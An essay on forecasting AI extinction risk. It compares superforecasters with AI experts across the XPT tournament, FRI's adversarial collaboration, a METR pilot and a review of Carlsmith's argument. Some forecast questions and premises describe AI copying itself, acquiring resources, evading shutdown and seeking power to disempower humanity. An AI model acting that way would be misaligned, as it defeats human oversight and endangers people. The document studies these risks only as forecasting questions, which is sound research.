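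| True correlation | Reliability of accuracy scores | Reliability of risk estimates | Expected correlation | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 95% |

So the test would very probably have found a strong relationship but could easily have missed a moderate one. On these assumptions, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3. At 0.3, someone one standard deviation above average in skill would tend to have a risk estimate 0.3 standard deviations above average. A correlation of that size would be worth knowing about, but it would leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

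A reliability of 0.3 for the accuracy scores is a guess, but the geopolitical tournament suggests it is reasonable. Scores there had a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, in seasons that usually had more than 100 questions. Shorter tests are less reliable, and by the standard Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.65 for 100 questions falls to about 0.41 for 38 and 0.27 for 20. FRI gave each XPT participant only a random subset of the short-run questions, although some people answered them all.

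The risk estimates may be unreliable too. When FRI asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. FRI then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When FRI later removed the lowest of the reference probabilities, several people chose the lowest one left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" rather than a definite number.

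When Karger described this result in 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected both groups to be less affected than the public, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect could matter. Different wording would add noise and weaken the correlation with accuracy if it moved some people's estimates much more than others', but the correlation would hardly change if everyone's estimate moved by the same factor, because people would stay in the same order.

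FRI's tests on several risks aren't independent confirmations, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A chance error that hid a relationship between short-run accuracy and estimates of one risk would probably have hidden it for the others.

The mix of questions could also hide a relationship between accuracy and extinction estimates. Expecting little change helped accuracy on the slow-moving subjects and hurt it on AI, and people who expected little change probably also gave low estimates of extinction. Low estimates would then go with better accuracy on the slow-moving subjects and worse accuracy on AI, and these opposite correlations would partly cancel out in the overall score, which could leave a correlation near zero.

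Scoring people on AI alone would avoid the cancellation but leave very few questions. If 38 questions have a reliability of 0.3, four of the same kind have a reliability of about 0.04, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.06. The four AI results that FRI highlighted may be more consistent than this calculation assumes, since anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all of them. But a score based on them would then mostly measure whether a person had anticipated a single surprise, the speed of AI progress.

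### The superforecasters' record

Because the correlations don't show which group to trust, people rely on other reasons. The obvious reason to trust the superforecasters is their long record of accurate predictions, which most experts lack. Hadshar adds that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than people who work in the field.

Superforecasters have a real record of accuracy, but it comes from questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, so it isn't evidence that they can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there is very little research on whether anyone can forecast such small probabilities accurately. Even on short-run questions in the XPT, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall, and they were less accurate on AI progress.

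Forecasters with good records can hold quite different views of AI risk, and not all of them give low estimates. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, five times the XPT superforecasters' median. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, also gave a much higher estimate of AI risk. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* warns that the two sets of forecasts are hard to compare because their definitions differ, but thinks this doesn't explain the whole gap. These forecasts don't show that the higher figures are right, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to join Metaculus or Samotsvety.

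Self-selection may have affected the XPT's figures. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters' median was higher than a full sample would have given. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts had been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, which would have made the experts' median too low. According to a commenter on FRI's announcement, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The commenter suggests that the experts who agreed to such an unusual project were unusually open to strange ideas, including arguments that the world might end, which would instead have made their median too high.

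### The experts' lead on AI

The experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks were closer than the superforecasters', which favours trusting the experts on existential risk because the groups' risk estimates differ most, in percentage points, on AI. The resolved AI results favour the experts' picture of AI progress by perhaps a few to one. But this supports their extinction estimates only if the superforecasters' low risk estimates came from expecting slow progress.

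FRI's follow-up survey suggests this was only a small part of the reason. FRI asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with their tournament forecasts of extinction caused by AI.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

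When the groups assumed that AGI would exist, the ratio between their estimates fell only from about nine to six, and the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. The follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Even so, the groups mainly disagreed about what would happen once AGI existed, and benchmark scores are poor evidence about that.

*The Extinction Tournament* also quotes at length an account that casts some doubt on how much the experts knew. It was written by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He believed he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only a fraction of the 169 participants, so he may have missed the best-informed ones. He was no more impressed by his fellow superforecasters,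 many of whom suspected that recent AI progress was just more hype.

The benchmark results are still a reason to give the experts somewhat more weight, but doing so changes a combined estimate by less than the eightfold gap between the groups. Weighting both groups equally gives an average of 1.7% for extinction caused by AI. Giving the experts three times as much weight raises this to 2.3%, and giving the superforecasters three times as much lowers it to 1.0%. The average comes close to the superforecasters' 0.38% only if they get nearly all the weight.

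Karger cautions against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He suggests checking whether a decision comes out the same with either group's figure, in which case there is no need to choose between them. In the XPT's surveys, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. The difference between 0.38% and 3% didn't matter, at least for that choice, but it does matter in Clancy's model.

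### Predicting other forecasters

The most direct evidence for low estimates comes from *intersubjective accuracy*, which is how well a person predicts what other forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues proposed such measures in 2022 for questions whose outcomes nobody can score in time, and the XPT used one, reciprocal scoring, for years after 2030.

The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. Hadshar reports the medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

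| Group | All members | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

Skill at predicting other people's forecasts arguably matters here because predicting events requires some of the same abilities, such as weighing evidence that others will also have seen. Hadshar cites evidence that people with this skill also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. When a group is accurate, predicting its answer also means predicting the truth.

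But someone can predict a group's answer perfectly even when that answer is wrong. On the Olympiad question, a perfect prediction of the median superforecaster's answer would have been 2035, ten years after AI won gold. So the ability to predict the XPT superforecasters' view of extinction can't show whether that view is accurate.

The superforecasters scored higher on this measure because they were better than the experts at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, whom they had often worked with before. They were no better at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar notes that their lead may therefore reflect familiarity within a small community rather than any wider skill.

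Within each group, the pattern could come from people assuming that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely, and wrongly guesses that others would say 10%, scores poorly even if 20% is right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best predictors' own estimates were well below their groups' medians. They must have been good at separating their own views from other people's. That skill counts in their favour, but a median from five experts is very uncertain.

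The XPT's short-run scores provide a check. If people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave low risk estimates because they were better forecasters in general, people who were more accurate on the resolved questions should also have tended to give low estimates, but they didn't. The link between intersubjective accuracy and short-run accuracy doesn't guarantee a link between short-run accuracy and low risk estimates. If *A* has a correlation of 0.5 with *B*, and *B* has a correlation of 0.5 with *C*, the correlation between *A* and *C* can be anything from −0.5 to 1. The short-run scores were too noisy for this result to refute the case for intersubjective accuracy, but it doesn't support the case either.

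### What the 2030 answers could add

The questions that resolve in 2030 will test whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight, on which the XPT has so far provided no evidence. Unreliability in both sets of scores will attenuate the correlation between them. If each set has a reliability of 0.3, even skill that lasted perfectly would produce a correlation of only 0.3. A correlation of 0.2 would then look weak, even though it would be two-thirds of the highest correlation we could expect.

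FRI also plans to check whether the people who do best on the 2030 questions hold different views on long-run risk. More questions would make the scores more reliable. If scores on 38 questions have a reliability of 0.3, it would take about 90 questions in total to reach 0.5 and about 355 to reach 0.8.

Many of the 2030 questions won't show whether the superforecasters or the experts are more accurate. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then, so the actual number will do little to distinguish them. The question about AGI by 2030 is more useful because the experts gave it a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If AGI arrives by then, that would strongly favour the experts. By their own answers, the superforecasters should then also raise their extinction estimates, since their median rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI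 by 2070. But the experts' estimate on the same assumption was 6%, and the arrival of AGI would not show which estimate was right.

Questions about harm from AI might be more relevant to catastrophe than questions about its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP panelists' estimates of the chance of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%, so superforecasters were, if anything, more worried about these smaller disasters. Assuming such an event happens, both groups saw a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. The two groups' forecasts are again too similar for an early disaster to favour either group, though it could still help to distinguish between individuals.

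LEAP could eventually provide a better test than the XPT, because it asks about AI every month and so should produce many more resolved AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute intends to identify LEAP's most accurate panelists and examine their beliefs about other subjects. The LEAP experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By the end of 2030 it should be clear which scenario came closer, and therefore which estimate applies, but not whether that estimate was accurate.

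## Structured debates about why superforecasters and concerned experts disagree on AI risk

Superforecasters and experts spent four months exchanging arguments in the XPT, with prizes for good ones, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views. Later, smaller studies of why the disagreement persisted suggest that the two sides disagree less about whether powerful AI will arrive than about what would happen afterwards.

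### Why the lack of agreement is a puzzle

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann about rational people who share the same *prior*, meaning the probability they would give before seeing any evidence. If they know each other's current estimates and know each other to be rational, they cannot disagree about the probability. The paper adds that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

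People with different priors can stay far apart even when they read the evidence the same way. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 25%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 1% and the second to about 77%. The gap grows from 25 percentage points to 76, though neither has made a mistake. To bring the first person up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely.

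Another, simpler explanation for the XPT result was that the participants had hardly debated AI. One participant wrote that comments and messages dropped off as the tournament went on, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the main arguments for AI risk.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

FRI tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI expected them to give a risk above 10%, and found many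 of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
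| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate doesn't seem to have been the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than expected. Only one gave a reason close to an argument about AI itself, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

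Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the disagreement this time. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and questioned AI risk specialists in three sessions. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

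The sceptics may still have missed one of the concerned group's arguments. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first point, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

It is not unusual for such projects to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had new studies to argue over, whereas FRI's participants had only each other's reasoning and the news.

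### How FRI scored the cruxes

FRI wanted to find *cruxes*, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Staff and participants suggested about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for about an hour's work each. For each crux, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their forecasts implied if the answer was no.

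A good crux has to be both uncertain and important. An event that would change everything is a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. FRI's measure, the *value of information*, combines the two. Let *u* be a person's present estimate of catastrophe, *c* the chance of a yes, and *u₁* and *u₀* the estimates after a yes and a no. Then:

value of information = *c* × *D*(*u₁*, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u₀*, *u*)

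where *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). This is the improvement in log score that the person expects from learning the answer. FRI divided it by the improvement the person would expect from an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen.

In one of FRI's examples, a person puts the risk at 20% and gives a crux a 35% chance of resolving yes. A yes would raise their estimate of the risk to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. Despite these shifts, the question is worth only 2.1% as much as the oracle, though it would still have ranked among the concerned group's best.

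People with very low estimates can't expect to change them much. As in the virology example, a person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to later being at 1% or higher.

### What evidence by 2030 would change

These are the groups' median answers for five of the cruxes.

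| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
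| The median XPT superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |

The crux that did most to narrow the disagreement between the groups was whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities in AI. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael would raise her estimate to 30.5% if evaluators found the abilities and lower it to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake's estimate would hardly change either way. FRI combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. On that basis, the expected gap between Blake and Yael shrinks by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

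Most of this expected narrowing comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if nothing alarming turns up. It also depends on the pair disagreeing about how likely the crux is to resolve yes. Yael put the chance at 31.5%. Weighted by that chance, Yael's estimates after a yes and after a no average 22.9%, the same as Yael's current estimate. The gap is expected to shrink only because Blake thought a yes less likely, at 15%. If two people agree on the chances of every near-term event, no such event can be expected to reduce the gap between them in percentage points, as long as the sceptic's estimate stays lower.

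The same crux matters more when the disagreement is measured as a ratio. If it resolved yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, so the concerned group's median would be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times. The sceptics didn't expect it to resolve yes, but a demonstration of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than any theoretical argument had.

Impressive AI results in areas such as mathematics would barely change either group's estimate of extinction risk. The sceptics gave higher odds than the concerned group that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and slightly higher odds on a question about AI coding (70% against 65%). If AI's results in mathematics since 2023 satisfy the question's terms, the sceptics' answers imply that their risk estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's answers imply that theirs would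 fall slightly.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Learning that the named safety researchers had become less worried would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 6%, but it had no informational value for the median sceptic. One sceptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Presumably, participants would take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that good evidence had appeared, rather than simply copying them.

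We should be careful with all of these conditional answers. FRI asked twice about a crux in which AI kills people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. The concerned group's median risk estimate if this happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version, which was lower than its estimate before these events. The three people who lowered their estimates because of political attention also belonged to a group that had mostly expected policy cruxes to matter little. So participants may be poor judges of what would change their minds, and the real effect of near-term evidence could be larger than 5%.

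### Where the groups agreed about the long run

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The two groups also gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the world's population or a severe fall in human well-being within 1,000 years, but they disagreed about when this would happen.

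| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

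Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. A long tail of tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. AI might be slow to gain physical abilities, and companies or governments might choose not to deploy it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with a median of 4% in the concerned group.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described this as strong disagreement about timing between two groups that are both worried, which is partly right. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the agreement over 1,000 years covers a broad set of outcomes, and the groups differed widely on extinction. The median probability that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. The sceptics gave a higher probability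 than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI.

The two groups also disagreed when the threshold was lower than extinction. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

### Starting points and burdens of proof

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The dispute was largely about which of these precedents fits AI.

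They also put the burden of proof in different places. Sceptics tended to list the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. With five steps that each have a 50% chance, the risk is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five, but about 97% if survival does. Both calculations are correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but each side still has to justify its list of required steps.

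Rosenberg and colleagues describe the concerned group as more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. One suggested that it follows from the position people are defending, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while people who predict continuity can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

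The reply has some force, but FRI selected these sceptics for their low estimates, so their resistance is weaker evidence than the same resistance from randomly chosen superforecasters would be. To test whether the difference in reasoning is general, researchers would have to see how the same people handle multi-step arguments on subjects they care less about.

### The METR and FRI pilot

In a small 2025 study, METR and FRI surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. They asked separately whether AI will speed up AI research and what a speed-up would do to the world, two questions that earlier debates had mixed together. The main question was whether, before 2029, AI would advance as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

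They measured this in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a developer doubles its computing power and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute rises fourfold.

| Assumption | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 20% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 18% | 20.5% |

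The assumption nearly closed the gap, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. But high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have given neither group much new information, because many already expected AI to achieve such scores by 2027.

The two groups stayed far apart on the effects of an acceleration. For each of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving in a single year, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. When asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which left the superforecasters' figures very low. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention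 to prevent the extreme outcomes.

This matches the XPT follow-up survey, where assuming AGI did little to reduce disagreement about extinction. But there were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few people could easily change the medians. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the eight don't represent AI experts in general.

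### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Good Judgment ran an exercise that shows more precisely where superforecasters disagree with the argument for AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had broken the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Open Philanthropy paid for superforecasters to review his report and give their own probabilities. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

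| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build safely than unsafely | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| They go on to disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
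| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so they considered a world with powerful AI that is hard to make safe twice as likely as he did. The last three rows multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, about 50 times lower. Their low estimate came from expecting people to contain the damage, not from expecting slow progress or thinking that AI safety is easy.

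The final premise, that permanent human disempowerment would destroy most of the future's value, is mostly an ethical claim, and a good forecasting record doesn't particularly qualify someone to judge it. Multiplying the probabilities of the other premises gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a tenfold gap.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also distort it. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. The product of a group's medians need not equal its median for the whole argument, and people may also not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones.

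Good Judgment labelled some of its reviewers as AI experts and others as non-experts. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether superforecasters who know the field are more worried, but the headline figures are medians of everyone's final forecasts, so they don't separate the effect of AI knowledge from that of forecasting skill. Carlsmith moved only slightly toward the superforecasters. He found little in their written reviews to persuade him and was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such a distant question.

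### Method, knowledge or worldview?

These studies make some explanations of the gap less likely. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments for AI risk and could repeat them, so ignorance of them can't be the main reason for their low estimates. A lack of technical knowledge could still matter, since 80 hours of reading and discussion isn't enough to make a generalist a machine-learning researcher. But it would not easily explain the Carlsmith results, because the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the more technical premises.

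The role of forecasting method in the disagreement is harder to judge. Several of the concerned participants had strong public track records on short-term questions, so accurate forecasters don't always give low estimates of AI risk. The superforecasters' habit of starting from precedent may still have lowered their estimates.

Worldview, the last of the three explanations, fits the results best but is also the vaguest. Expecting institutions to cope with a crisis is a forecast, and superforecasters have a record on questions about governments. But no resolved question has tested whether their skill transfers to a crisis caused by something more capable than the people responding to it. If it does, their low probabilities for the later premises deserve a lot of weight.

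In the adversarial collaboration, every superforecaster was a sceptic and every concerned participant was a domain expert, so any difference between the groups could come from training, knowledge or the views for which FRI had picked them. To separate these explanations, a study would need to include superforecasters who are worried about AI and AI researchers who are not. Worldview would be the better explanation if the worried superforecasters named the same cruxes as the worried researchers, and forecasting method would be the better one if they named the same cruxes as the other superforecasters.

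## Base rates, the status quo and fast exponential trends

If the superforecasters' method helps explain their low AI forecasts, the most likely reason is that they start from precedent. They look up how often similar events have happened, assume that things will mostly stay as they are, and adjust in small steps as news arrives. This approach scores well on elections and recessions, but it can produce large errors, all in the same direction, when a quantity doubles every few months.

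### Why the habit works on ordinary questions

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives the example of a typical tournament question, whether a certain country will enter a recession in the next year. Suppose countries of this kind have entered a recession in 10% of past years. One forecaster answers 10% for each of 100 such countries, and ten of them go into recession, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. Another reads alarming news about 30 of the countries and answers 40% for those and 10% for the rest. If the news has no predictive value, three of the 30 go into recession, and the second forecaster gets a worse score of 0.117.

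Small adjustments also help. If half the year passes without a recession and the risk is spread evenly, a 10% forecast should fall to about 5%. Even a forecaster who always said 0% would score 0.10, almost as good as the base rate. Such events are fairly rare and don't become steadily more likely from year to year, so a forecaster who stays close to the base rate is seldom far wrong for long.

### What happens when a quantity multiplies

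If a quantity doubles every year and has just gone from 50 to 100, a forecaster who expects it to keep adding 50 a year will predict 150, 200 and 250 for the next three years. The actual figures will be 200, 400 and 800, so the forecasts will be too low by 25%, 50% and 69%.

Frequent updating doesn't fix this error. A year later the forecaster starts from the correct figure of 200, adds last year's increase of 100, and predicts 300. The actual figure is 400, so the forecast is again 25% too low. Each miss looks modest, so it is easy to treat as bad luck.

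Forecasts of METR's time horizon depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster in LEAP expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, 255 days later. If the time horizon doubles every *d* days, it will reach 1.5 × 2^(255/*d*) hours by then. A forecast of 3.5 hours implies a doubling time of 209 days, or about seven months.

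METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which came out nearly three months before the survey, gives three doubling times for different periods.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 1.5 hours |
| Superforecasters' median | 209 days (implied) | 3.5 hours |
| Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
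| Trend since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

METR calculated these trends for tasks that AI completes half the time, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found a similar trend for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, with time horizons about one-fifth as long.

The typical superforecaster expected AI to keep improving at almost exactly its long-run rate, and gave little weight to the faster recent trend. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours was nearly the same.

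There were reasons to distrust the recent trend. It covered few models, and when METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argued that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing budgets. But these are reasons to be unsure which trend would hold. Someone with no view on that could take the geometric mean of the three results, about 6.2 hours, which is close to Todd's forecast of six hours.

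The forecast also depends on the starting date. If the model with the 1.5-hour record had come out two months before the survey, counting from its release would raise the long-run trend's forecast from 3.7 to 4.6 hours. METR published a figure of just over three hours before the survey had closed, so the time horizon would have to almost stop growing to end the year at 3.5 hours. The official record might still finish near 3.5 hours, because METR has trouble measuring the newest systems. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, several models had no published 80% figure as of October.

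The forecasters also expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2028. Going from 3.5 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, or one every 10 to 20 months, depending on when in 2028 it happens. The experts' median of 2030 implies one doubling every 29 to 39 months. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions may not be exactly consistent.

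### Benchmarks and S-shaped curves

A benchmark score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Converting scores to odds makes such a curve easier to extrapolate. A rise from 2% (one right answer for every 49 wrong ones) to 4% (one for every 24) about doubles the odds.

The *log-odds* of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, about the same as a rise from 10% to 19%, which adds 0.75. Todd says his forecasts were low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a system that had gone from 2% to 4% was making the kind of progress that would later take it from 10% to about 20%, rather than to 12%.

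Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in half a year. The table extends that rise in three ways.

| Half-years after the 2% score | Constant step in log-odds | Straight line | Constant doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 15% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 42% | 12% | 64% |
| 7 | 75% | 16% | Over 100% |
| 9 | 93% | 20% | Over 100% |

A forecaster who assumes that a benchmark score rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year could expect the benchmark to take decades to solve, even if its progress follows an S-shaped curve that would leave it nearly solved in four and a half years.

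FrontierMath fits this pattern fairly well. The record was 2% at the end of November 2024 and 19% in the summer of 2025, when LEAP panelists made their forecasts. If the second figure is dated to mid-August, a constant pace in log-odds gives about 46% for the end of 2025 and 91% for mid-September 2026. The actual scores were 41% and 94%. The typical expert had expected 55% for the end of 2027.

We should not make too much of this, because it is easy to pick the right curve after seeing the answer. The result also depends on a starting score close to zero, where small differences matter. If the first record had been 1%, the same method would have given 55% for the end of 2025, 14 points too high. The method would also have missed the jump on MATH in 2022, as a straight line would have. Near the top of the scale, it predicts small gains. The step that raises a score from 2% to 4% raises a score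 of 90% only to 95%. If a test contains faulty questions, scores may level off before reaching 95%.

### Forecasts of AI spending

The XPT gives more direct evidence of the habit because teams wrote down their reasons. One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the answers with assumptions made by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

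| Source | Expected yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% |
| XPT experts | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91% |

Even the top of the range for experts, who came from several fields, is well below the bottom of Epoch's.

The table makes the superforecasters look somewhat more cautious about the near future than they were, because their range is an average over the 26 years from 2024 to 2050. A comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a post in which Hadshar judges these forecasts, gives a median of $100 million for 2030. Reaching that from the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024 would take growth of 19% a year. Growth after 2030 would have to drop below 6% a year to match the long-run average. But even 19% is far less than Epoch's lowest figure.

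Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that many forecasters estimated current costs and applied a "modest multiplier". Those with higher forecasts instead considered what AI companies could afford, or what governments had spent on projects such as the Apollo programme, and assumed that spending would rise quickly toward that level.

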